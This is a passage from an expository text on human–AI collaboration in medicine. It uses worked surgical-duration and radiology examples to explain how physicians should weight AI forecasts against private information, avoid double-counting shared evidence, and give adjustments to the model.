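Suppose a surgeon always uses $w = 0.5$. For a routine operation, the AI correctly forecasts 120 minutes, and she guesses 105. For another operation, the AI again forecasts 120, but she knows the patient has adhesions, bands of scar tissue she will have to cut through. She estimates 150, and the operation takes 165.

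| | Routine operation | Adhesions only the surgeon knows about |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 120 | 120 |
| Surgeon's own estimate | 105 | 150 |
| Average of the two | 112.5 | 135 |
| Right answer | 120 | 165 |
| Error of the average | 7.5 too short | 30 too short |

In the routine case, she had nothing to add and should have adopted the forecast. In the case with adhesions, the average misses by twice as much as her own unaided estimate. No weight from 0 to 1 would have fixed this, because they all give answers between 120 and 150, short of 165. The formula reaches 165 only at $w = -0.5$, which means moving away from the AI's forecast.

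The right answer is higher than both estimates because they are too low for different reasons. Her 150 minutes include 105 for a routine operation, which is 15 too low, and 45 for the adhesions. The AI's 120 is right for a routine operation but leaves out the adhesions. Adding her 45 minutes to the AI's 120 gives 165.

More generally, let $a$ be the AI's forecast, $s$ what the surgeon would guess from the shared information alone, and $u$ the minutes that her private information is worth. Her own estimate is $s + u$. If the AI uses the shared information correctly, the right answer is $a + u$, and the error of the weighted average is

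$$w a + (1-w)(s+u) - (a+u) = (1-w)(s-a) - w u$$

The first term is the part of her misjudgment of the shared facts that remains in her answer. The second is the part of her private information that she leaves out. A higher $w$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so no constant weight removes both. With $w = 0.5$, the terms are $-7.5$ and 0 in the routine case, and $-7.5$ and $-22.5$ in the case with adhesions.

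A constant weight can still be sensible sometimes. In the earlier example, the surgeon's estimates varied by 30 minutes for irrelevant reasons, and the best combined forecast always moved 39% of the way from the AI's number to hers. This works if she knows about equally much about every patient and can't tell knowledge from noise in her disagreement with the AI, but it works badly if she usually knows nothing special and occasionally knows something decisive, such as that a patient has adhesions.

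### Telling people what the AI uses

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested for naive advice weighting in an experiment with online workers, not physicians. Participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%. They relied on it too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not, as the surgeon does in the two operations above.

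In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. People became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm, and their error fell by 25%. A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging by steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and the error fell by 34%. For the surgeon, this would mean starting from 120 minutes and adding only the extra time she expects the adhesions to take, without using her low guess for the routine part of the operation.

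Surgeons may not respond to this as well as online workers did. Someone hired to predict sales of unfamiliar products has little reason to defend their own reading of the data, but a surgeon has done the operation many times and may not accept that the AI judges the routine part better. She would have some reason to doubt it if the hospital had few records of that procedure.

A list of inputs can also mislead her. If it includes the number of earlier abdominal operations, she may conclude that the AI has already allowed for scar tissue and add nothing, although it can only have allowed for the amount usual in such patients. Or she may see that scar tissue is not listed and add the full 45 minutes, counting part of it twice. She needs to work out how what she knows relates to the listed inputs, which is harder than checking whether it is listed.

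In a 2021 concept paper, Fügener and Schiffels proposed testing this idea with physicians. The physicians would predict surgical durations at a German university hospital under three conditions: no advice, AI advice, and AI advice with information about what the AI's prediction includes. The paper reports no results, so the best evidence that such information helps still comes from the online workers.

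### Explanations and trust

Explainable AI shows which inputs drove its output. For an operation, it might show that the patient's weight added 12 minutes to the forecast and the surgeon's record subtracted 8. This is more detailed than a list of inputs, but it draws attention to the information the AI used. A surgeon deciding whether to override the forecast needs to know what information was left out.

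*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration Under Information Asymmetry* tested how explanations of an AI's predictions affected healthcare professionals who were forecasting surgical durations. In a 2×2 experiment, participants received the predictions with or without explanations, and the AI had either the same information as they did or less. They trusted the AI less when it had less information. Explanations significantly raised trust in both settings, but the higher trust did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate.

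It is reasonable to trust an AI less when it lacks relevant facts. An explanation should restore that trust for a routine operation, where the surgeon has nothing to add. But for the patient with adhesions, an explanation that moves the surgeon from $w = 0.5$ to $w = 0.8$ changes her estimate from 135 minutes to 126, which is further from the truth. A general rise in trust increases the AI's weight in every case, but the surgeon needs to adjust that weight from case to case.

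Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested how explaining AI advice affects diagnostic accuracy. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real cases each. The students estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses before and after receiving advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students received the advice with an explanation and others without. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

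The paper gives a net benefit of 3.2 points, but that seems to count only the gains. Weighting the 4.3-point gain when the advice was right and the 4.6-point loss when it was wrong by how often each occurred gives $0.734 \times 4.3 - 0.266 \times 4.6$, or about 1.9 points. Explanations still helped on balance because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. They would help less, or do harm, in cases selected for the AI's weaknesses, such as patients about whom it lacks an important fact.

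The students did not become much better at telling good advice from bad. They responded as if the AI were right 88.2% of the time when explained advice was correct and 79.2% of the time when it was wrong, both above the true rate. The students who were least sure of the diagnosis beforehand gained 13.8 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 14.4 from explanations of wrong advice. But an experienced surgeon who has seen the scar tissue in an earlier operation is unlikely to be swayed so easily.

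*Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, predicts nearly the opposite. In its model, detailed explanations make people follow fewer bad recommendations but also ignore more good ones, and accuracy improves overall. The difference may arise because explanations in the model change people's beliefs about how good the algorithm is, while the students seem to have taken them as arguments for the diagnosis. The model also predicts that detailed explanations can require more mental effort just when someone is short of time, faces a complex task and doubts the algorithm. A surgeon reviewing the next day's list between two operations would often be in that position.

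### Radiologists who knew the patient's history

The most careful test of how professionals combine private information with an AI's output comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist assessed X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. This design let the researchers separate the effect of the history from that of the AI.

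For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The radiologists came 4.0% closer to this standard when they had the patient's history. Access to the AI made no significant difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

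When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But they did no better on average, because gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. They did better with the AI when it gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the answers of radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and worsened the answers of those who would have been confident that the disease was absent. About 48% of the radiologists improved with assistance, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

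The radiologists' own judgments did add useful information. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Statistically combining its probabilities with those the radiologists gave without seeing the AI's raised the AUC to 0.88. The radiologists did not achieve that gain when they did the combining themselves. Some of the gain may come from a second look at the X-ray rather than from the patient's history.

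The five specialists also had the clinical history, so a radiologist who reads it is more likely to agree with them. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, including one based on the other participants' assessments. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and a current model could read the history too. Radiologists would then have less information that the AI lacks, but they would probably handle the rest in the same way.

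The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and required them to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. This was the same kind of information that reduced the online workers' errors by a quarter. The study had no comparison group without this information, so it may have helped the radiologists somewhat, but it was clearly not enough for them to benefit from the AI.

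#### How the radiologists went wrong

To find out what the radiologists did with the AI's probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that works with odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form,

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should change the odds. Someone who reasons correctly gives this evidence and their own view a weight of 1 each ($b = d = 1$), and counts as evidence only what the AI's output adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute such underuse more to people's overconfidence in their own information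 than to distrust of the AI.

The model also fitted the data best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain condition, so the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI gives 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, which is about 3.9 times the original odds. If the AI had used completely separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply her own odds by 3.9 too, which gives 79%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so if anything, it is a reason for her to lower her 50%.

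With the estimated weight of 0.26, she multiplies her odds by only $3.9^{0.26} \approx 1.4$ and arrives at 59%, which is still a move in the wrong direction. In the experiment, likewise, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The two mistakes partly offset each other in this example. If the radiologist gave the AI full weight but still counted the shared evidence twice, her estimate would be 79% instead of 59%. Persuading people to trust AI more could therefore make their diagnoses worse if they double-count shared evidence.

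### Counting the same evidence twice

The same problem arises in forecasting how long surgery will take. Suppose similar operations take 120 minutes on average, and the surgeon and the AI both forecast 150 for a particular patient. If both added 30 minutes because the patient is very heavy, the best estimate is still 150. If the AI added 30 for the patient's weight and the surgeon, without considering weight, added 30 for scar tissue, the best estimate is about 180. Averaging the forecasts gives 150 in both cases, and adding both adjustments to the average gives 180 in both. To choose the right method, the surgeon has to know why each forecast is above average.

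When the surgeon's own estimate is one of the model's inputs, as in the Busan spine study, she may take the forecast's agreement with her as confirmation, even though the forecast is partly based on her estimate.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the general problem. They define the value of a piece of information as the most that it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it perfectly. When the loss is the squared error, this is the reduction in variance. The effect of showing someone the AI's output is then

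$$\text{effect of assistance} = \text{value the AI adds to what the person knows} - \text{loss from combining the two badly}$$

More information never makes a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, but it can for anyone who makes mistakes in combining it with what they already know. An AI forecast may be highly accurate on its own yet add little to what a particular physician knows. In that case, even a small mistake in combining the two can outweigh the forecast's benefit.

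The model's central quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. Amin and colleagues assume that people ignore the overlap and ask who decides best as the AI becomes more capable:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human with AI | Human with AI | AI alone |
| Middle | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone |
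| High | Human alone | Human alone or AI alone | AI alone |

When a physician and an AI draw on mostly the same information, showing her the AI's forecast is never the best arrangement. She gains little from advice based on facts she already has, and counting those facts twice does more harm than the advice does good.

According to the model, physicians benefit most from an AI whose information differs from theirs, so a forecast based on thousands of other surgeons' cases should help more than one based on the physician's own estimate. In every row, the AI alone eventually does best, but this result assumes that people keep making the same mistake while the AI improves. Amin and colleagues conclude that people need to learn to use AI better to keep contributing.

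### Do people with AI beat the AI alone?

Across many kinds of task, people usually do better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI would do by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone.

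Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, with a shortfall of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down that result by whether people or the AI performed better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains.

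For surgical durations, the older analysis may be more relevant, because the 2026 analysis excluded experiments with simple predictive models, the kind most hospitals use to forecast durations. In the study by Kwong and colleagues, the AI's average error was only 3.5 minutes smaller than the surgeons', so the two may be close enough in accuracy for a combined forecast to be more accurate than either alone. The averages are a weak guide to any single task, because the results differed greatly between experiments, and so did the information available to the people and the AI.

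In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and the AI alone. In their review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though the reviewers consider the evidence preliminary.

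#### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a physician and an AI together beat either one alone on yes-or-no questions. If the physician keeps the shared answer whenever she and the AI agree, the result depends only on their disagreements. To beat the AI, she must overrule it in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. To beat her own performance without it, she must accept more good corrections from the AI than bad ones.

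Suppose a physician and an AI each predict whether 100 patients will need an intensive-care bed. The AI is correct for 80 patients and the physician for 70. Both are correct for 60, so only the physician is correct for 10, only the AI for 20, and neither for 10. If she sticks to her own view in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she corrects 5 of the AI's errors and introduces 10 new ones. The final predictions are correct for 75 patients, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would. The meta-analyses show the same pattern, and here it appears without any bias against AI on her part.

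If the AI is right more often than the physician, overruling it at random loses more correct answers than it gains on average, because the AI is right in more of their disagreements. The physician has to choose the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right. Suppose that she overrules the AI for 8 of the 10 patients about whom only she is right and for 4 of the 20 about whom only the AI is right. The final answers are then right for 84 patients. Private information can help her if it lets her identify which forecasts to overrule. For example, knowing that a patient's family has arranged care at home gives her a reason to reject the forecast for that patient, but not for the next one.

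Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap" in their analysis of seven clinical case studies. When the AI is much stronger, people correct it less often, so they may fail to use what they know in the few cases where it matters. Whether physicians correct the AI depends on how well they notice a faulty output and, separately, on how well they use a fact they know it lacks.

A formula can instead combine the physician's judgment with the AI forecast. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), it is well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments can outperform either alone. Examples include the radiologists' 0.88 and Ibrahim and Kim's combined models of surgical duration. In both cases, physicians' judgments improved the forecast, but the physicians did not decide how much weight their judgments received.

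#### Evidence for the other side

Some people do improve on the AI they work with. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Working with it also improved their performance on questions it could not answer by itself, where they could not have copied the right answer from it. The paper attributes the gains to skills such as getting useful information from the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree.

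GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct. But the study suggests that how people and AI work together matters. Someone who can question an AI and add facts as they go has more options than a surgeon who sees "120 minutes" on a screen. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using AI information to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on its content, the information led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions as well as accept or reject a recommendation, and a single weight on advice can't describe that kind of influence.

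Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They also found larger improvements over people alone when the AI gave explanations. The experiments they compared differed in other ways, so neither finding shows that dividing the work or explaining the output caused the gains. Dividing the work would suit surgical planning, though, since the AI could estimate the routine part of an operation and the surgeon could estimate only the effect of what she knows and the AI does not.

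### When private information is enough

Private information makes a better forecast than the AI's possible, but the physician may still fail to produce one. Suppose a surgeon always averages her estimate with the AI's in the two kinds of operation described at the start of this section. Her error is 7.5 minutes larger than the AI's in every routine operation and 15 minutes smaller, 30 instead of 45, in every operation with adhesions. By mean absolute error, she beats the AI alone only if more than a third of her patients have adhesions that she knows about and the AI does not. If we square the errors, which gives large misses more weight, the threshold falls to one patient in 21.

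The case for letting a physician override the forecast depends partly on how much worse one long overrun is than many small inaccuracies. A hospital that has to cancel the last patient's operation after an overrun might reasonably accept the small inaccuracies to avoid overruns.

A surgeon who adds time only for adhesions and leaves routine forecasts alone does better than the AI, however rare adhesions are. Her addition doesn't have to be exact. If the AI forecasts 120 minutes and the right addition is 45, adding any amount less than 90 brings the forecast closer to the truth. But the adhesions must be real, they must lengthen the operation, and the AI must not have allowed for them already. If the 120 minutes already included 30 because the patient had three earlier operations, only 15 more would be needed. Adding 45 would then make the forecast 30 minutes too long, twice the original error.

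## Passing physicians' knowledge to the AI

A surgeon who knows about a patient's adhesions can correct the AI's forecast herself, or she can tell the AI about them and let it revise the forecast. If the AI uses her private information well, that information is a reason to consult her but not to give her the final say.

Statisticians have used surgeons' estimates this way for years. At the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, where planners relied mainly on surgeons' own estimates, Meester and van Ophem (2010) found that statistical models could cut costs substantially, but the surgeons' predictions were still a key input. The combined models in *Is Expert Input Valuable?* also used the physician's forecast. In both cases the surgeon gives a full forecast, such as 150 minutes, and the model must estimate how much of it reflects information the model doesn't already have.

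### Asking for an adjustment

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose that the hospital ask the surgeon how much the AI should change its forecast to allow for facts it does not use, rather than how long the operation will take. They call her answer the private information adjustment. For the patient with adhesions, she would say "add 45 minutes".

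When a physician forecasts the whole operation, she also has to judge facts the AI also has, such as the patient's age and the type of procedure, and her judgment of them varies from day to day. The AI already handles those facts consistently, so this variation only obscures what she alone knows. The new question avoids most of this variation.

A simplified calculation shows how much it can matter whether the surgeon gives a full forecast or only an adjustment. As before, suppose the facts only she knows typically shift the duration by 24 minutes. Her random error is 20 minutes when she judges the shared information and 10 minutes when she judges the effect of her private facts. If she gives a full forecast, the AI can subtract what she would usually say about a patient with the same shared information. The result still contains both of her errors, with a combined variance of $20^2 + 10^2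 = 500$, along with the effect of the private facts. If she gives only an adjustment for those facts, the error variance is $10^2 = 100$.

The AI should not take either number at face value, because an unusually large one is probably large partly by mistake. Suppose it multiplies what she reports by some fraction $k$. With $S$ for the variance of the private facts (the signal) and $N$ for the variance of her errors (the noise), the expected squared error is $(1-k)^2 S + k^2 N$. The best fraction is $k = S/(S+N)$, and the squared error that remains is

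$$\frac{S \times N}{S + N}$$

This is $576 \times 500 / 1{,}076 \approx 268$ for the full forecast, a typical error of about 16 minutes, and $576 \times 100 / 676 \approx 85$ for the adjustment, a typical error of about 9 minutes. The last column of the table adds the variance of 1,024 that nobody can foresee.

| What the surgeon gives the AI | Fraction the AI should use | Error about the private facts (minutes) | Error of the duration forecast (minutes) |
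|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 24 | 40 |
| A full forecast | 54% | 16 | 36 |
| An adjustment | 85% | 9 | 33 |
| Her private facts, without error | 100% | 0 | 32 |

Changing the question improves the duration forecast by less than three minutes, a modest gain. But perfect knowledge of the private facts would improve it by only eight minutes, and the adjustment achieves nearly seven of those.

The benefit of asking for an adjustment depends on the kind of error the surgeon makes. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for a full forecast and asking for an adjustment work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster, and that the adjustment's advantage grows with her random error about shared information and shrinks with her random error about private information. If her error about the shared facts doubled to 40 minutes, a full forecast would leave an error of 21 minutes about the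 private facts, while an adjustment would still leave 9. If instead her error about the private facts tripled to 30 minutes, a full forecast would leave 20 and an adjustment 19. Asking for an adjustment therefore helps when a surgeon knows of a specific complication and can judge how much time it will add, but does little when she only has a bad feeling about the case.

The calculation assumes that she reports what she really believes, and that her two errors average out to zero and are independent of each other and of the private facts. A constant bias would do little harm, since the AI could learn it from her past answers and subtract it. The AI also needs those past answers to estimate $S$ and $N$, which is a problem for a newly hired surgeon, who has few of them.

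Adding a fixed fraction of the physician's request is also right only if her knowledge roughly follows a bell curve. Under the 85% rule, the AI would add 38 minutes when she asks for 45. But suppose she answers "nothing to add" for 24 patients and "two hours" for the twenty-fifth. An error of 10 minutes could hardly produce the two-hour answer, so the AI should add almost the full two hours.

The assumption most likely to fail in a hospital is that the physician can keep the two kinds of information apart. She may still count some facts twice, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, lists double counting as one way people's adjustments make computer forecasts worse.

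Ibrahim, Kim and Tong tested their predictions in controlled experiments with students and online workers, and the results supported the predictions. These participants were not physicians. A surgeon may be used to thinking about an operation as a whole, so she might need help answering the new question. In studies that *Forecasting* reviews, people made better adjustments when they split the judgment into easier tasks or could look up what had happened in similar past situations. A booking form could, for example, show the surgeon how long her last ten operations on patients with adhesions took. Most research on adjustments comes from the laboratory, though.

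The third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* also directed people to their private information, but the people still made the final prediction. Here the AI makes the final prediction, so it can give less weight to the answers of a surgeon whose past adjustments were too large.

The surgeon could also tell the AI that the patient has adhesions and let it estimate how many minutes they will add. If the hospital has hundreds of records of patients with adhesions, the AI can probably estimate this better than she can. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to operational planning outside medicine, where human planners have traditionally reviewed and adjusted the computer's forecasts. An AI agent revises the forecast instead, using a restricted set of actions and citing evidence for each. One reason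 for this is that planners' changes can be biased or exaggerated, and planners sometimes don't record why they made them. But a surgeon who can't explain what she knows may still be able to estimate its effect in minutes, and in that case it works better for her to adjust the forecast herself.

### Patients the AI cannot tell apart

The adjustment relies on the surgeon to recognize when she knows something useful. A hospital can also use its records to find out when she does. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of patients that algorithms cannot tell apart and then check whether physicians can.

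They start from a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that the hospital could realistically use. A group of patients $G$ is algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in that class,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in G)| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. In other words, none of the models gives noticeably higher predictions to the patients in the group who turn out to have higher outcomes. The patients need not be identical. Two hernia patients may differ in age and weight and still belong to the same group, as long as no model in the class can use those differences to predict whose operation will take longer.

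In each such group, as with the bleeding patients, a line fitted to past cases predicts the outcome from the physician's judgment. For a new patient, the program uses the line for that patient's group. If physicians' judgments in a group have no relation to the outcomes, the line is flat and the judgments don't affect the prediction. Past outcomes therefore determine how much weight the program gives the physician's judgment for each kind of patient.

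#### Collapsed lungs

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition as the class of models. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Five radiologists voted to decide the correct answer for each X-ray, and three others served as the physicians. Overall, the three did no better than the algorithms.

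All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%. Their identical answers could not separate the patients in this group who had a collapse from those who did not, but the radiologists could tell some of them apart. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse while recognizing 84.0% of those with one.

These percentages work out to 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without. The algorithms always answered yes and were right about 106 patients. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107, so replacing the algorithms' answers with one radiologist's would have added at most one correct answer. But the radiologists' answers did carry information. A patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapse. A "yes" from the first radiologist raises it to 79%, and a "no" lowers it to 49%. The radiologist's opinion is therefore more useful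 as an input to a forecast than as a way to overrule it.

The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so they had no information the algorithms lacked. They noticed something in it that eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might detect it too. If the radiologists had also seen the patient's history, they might have added more.

#### Admitting patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues ran a test with private information on the emergency-room data, where adding the physicians' decisions improved predictions by a statistically insignificant 6%. For each of their seven groups of patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, they considered three options: admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the physician decide. That gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible policies, which they evaluated on 724 patients.

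One policy leaves the decision to physicians only in the group where their judgment seemed to add most, and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome and 53.6% of those who did not. Physicians alone admitted 99.7% and 77.0%, respectively. Among the 724 patients, the policy would have avoided roughly 100 unnecessary admissions but sent home about eight patients who needed care, compared with one sent home by the physicians. Alur and colleagues caution that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because its 97.4% falls short of the 99% that guidelines expect.

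The advantage also has less to do with the physicians' knowledge than it seems. Simply admitting everyone with a bleeding score above 2, with no physician's judgment of individual patients, caught 97% of adverse outcomes in the full sample, while admitting 57% of patients who had none. The small remaining advantage may be partly luck, since with 2,187 policies and 724 patients, some policies will look good by chance.

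### What models gain from reading text

Asking physicians questions takes their time, and they have often already written down the answer. Noorchenarboo, Kwong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking text encoding strategies in multimodal clinical data*, studied 180,370 elective operations at three hospitals in London, Ontario. Adding the short procedure description that a clinician types when booking an operation reduced the best model's mean absolute error from 34.8 to 26.4 minutes, or by about 24%. In urology, the error fell from 38.0 to 24.3 minutes.

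Most hospitals' models already have much of this seemingly private information. The models without text had the surgical specialty and the type of anaesthesia, but not a procedure code or the surgeon's identity, so the description mainly added which operation the surgeon was going to perform. Even crude methods, such as checking for the 99 most common phrases, reduced the error to between 29 and 31 minutes. Small language models achieved the rest of the reduction, probably by making better use of words such as "bilateral" or "revision", which can indicate a much longer operation.

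Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing what notes about the individual patient add to a forecast in *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*. They studied 4,526 operations at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The language model Qwen3 extracted descriptions of each child's anatomy from the notes, and in a check of 500 cases it was 93% to nearly 100% accurate, depending on the feature. Adding these descriptions reduced the average error in forecast surgery duration from 11.9 minutes to 11.4, but made the forecasts slightly worse in a simpler version of the forecasting network.

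The anatomical notes were among the least important inputs. The type of procedure mattered most, followed by the surgeon's written plan and the diagnosis. As in Ontario, the most useful text described what the surgeon meant to do. But these were short, common operations, averaging 39 minutes, so a particular child's anatomy could not change the duration much. Anatomical notes could well matter more for a patient's second abdominal operation.

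Reported improvements are larger when the AI is compared with weaker forecasts. HLTH (2026), a health-technology conference organizer, describes a test at the Mayo Clinic on 643 cardiovascular procedures. A model from the company Opmed that read physicians' notes had an average error of 0.564 hours, against 1.13 hours for conventional scheduling. Some of that gain must come from the notes and some from the structured data, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Danford (2024), in *Study: AI improves surgical case length predictions*, reports an error of 46.4 minutes for a text-reading model and 120.0 minutes for the record system's estimates. Estimates that are off by two hours on average could be improved a lot even without text.

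The software that reads the notes also matters. *AI models improve prediction of surgical complications using preoperative clinical notes* (Danford, 2025) describes a study of nearly 85,000 notes in which language models predicted complications better than older text-processing methods. The language models in the Ontario study date from around 2019 and were given only a line or so about each operation, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could learn from full operation reports.

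### Speech and charting habits

Much of what a physician learns from a patient never reaches the notes. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record the consultation and draft a note from it. A forecasting model given the full transcript could use the fact that a patient's daughter can take him in on Friday, even if the physician left this out of the note. It's hard to say how much transcripts would improve forecasts, but they would probably help more with discharge dates, which depend on family and housing, than with time in the operating room.

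A model can pick up knowledge that nobody has stated. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) describes CONCERN, a system that looks for signs in the electronic record that a nurse is worried about a patient. A worried nurse watches the patient more closely, and this shows in the record, for instance in comments beside the vital signs. Colleagues rarely read those comments, although there is evidence that a nurse's concern justifies intervening before the vital signs change. The system learns which charting patterns tend to precede deterioration and alerts the care team.

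*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021) sets out a randomized trial of the system at two sites, with deaths, length of stay and unplanned transfers to intensive care among its outcomes. Those outcomes measure whether the alerts improve care, but not how much the nurses' worry improves a forecast. CONCERN also forecasts deterioration, not the duration of an operation. Still, it transfers private information without requiring anyone to fill in a form or overrule a machine.

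It also shows how much an AI can still depend on people. If nurses stopped noticing that a patient looked worse, or if software took over their charting, the signal would weaken or disappear. The hospital would still need nurses' observations, but nurses could contribute them without having authority over the forecast.

### What better records cannot capture

Nobody knows how much of the remaining error in AI forecasts comes from missing private information and how much from unpredictable events.

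Physicians learn some facts only after the AI has made its forecast. A patient may develop a chest infection the week before surgery, or mention on the morning of the operation that he has restarted his blood thinners. Running the model again helps only if someone enters the new fact first, and a surgeon with ten minutes to spare may find it quicker to change the plan herself. If she discovers a problem only after the incision, it was not private information at the planning stage, since neither she nor the AI could have used it then.

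A record cannot contain a decision the surgeon has not yet made. She may wait for the latest scan before choosing between keyhole and open surgery. The AI could estimate from her past cases how likely each choice is, or give a forecast for each, say 110 minutes for keyhole surgery and 170 for open. Once she decides, the hospital knows which forecast to use. The choice of operation remains hers because she is responsible for the treatment, whether or not she is better than the AI at predicting its length.

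Patients also tell physicians things they do not want in the record. A man might admit that he drinks heavily, which could complicate his recovery, and ask his doctor not to write it down. More thorough recording would make this worse, because he might not mention his drinking if he knew software was transcribing the conversation. The physician can partly solve this with an adjustment, telling the AI to add two days to the expected stay without giving the reason, although a colleague who sees the extra days may guess that there is one.

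In each of these cases, the physician knows something the AI has no access to, and an override is one way to get it into the plan. A box on the booking screen for extra minutes or days would often serve the same purpose. This private information best justifies giving physicians the final say when the hospital has no such box, when there is no time to use it, or when the AI would use the information less well than the physician.

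## When the person who knows more wants something different

A surgeon who knows about a patient's adhesions may have a reason to leave them out of her estimate. Booking 120 minutes instead of 165 may let her fit another patient into her day in the operating room. The hospital needs an accurate estimate, while she would like to do both operations. She still knows more than the AI, but that alone is no longer enough reason to let her set the schedule.

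The staff of a ward can have a similar reason to hide a free bed. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) models the choice as a game between wards. A ward that reports a free bed gets a new patient and more work for its nurses, while the benefit of shorter queues is spread over the whole hospital. If every other ward hides its beds, one ward that reports its own hardly shortens the queue. Each ward therefore does best by hiding beds as long as the others do, even if all of them would prefer that every ward reported them.

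Caution can have the same effect as avoiding work. In Relias Media's *To smooth discharge, check bed 'life cycle'*, a specialist named Whitcomb says that staff at hospitals more than 80% full believe at midday that they are 120% full, because clinicians have saved beds "just in case". Staff send patients elsewhere and then find 20 free beds at eight in the evening.

### Motive or optimism

Surgeons may give short estimates without meaning to. People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they gain nothing by it, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Katt and colleagues looked for it in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* and found that, over 759 operations, nine surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3%, but not the time they spent operating. Optimism about their own speed can't explain that. They may have paid little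 attention to the anaesthesia and preparation, which other people do, or they may have deliberately lowered the total because it determines whether a case fits into the day.

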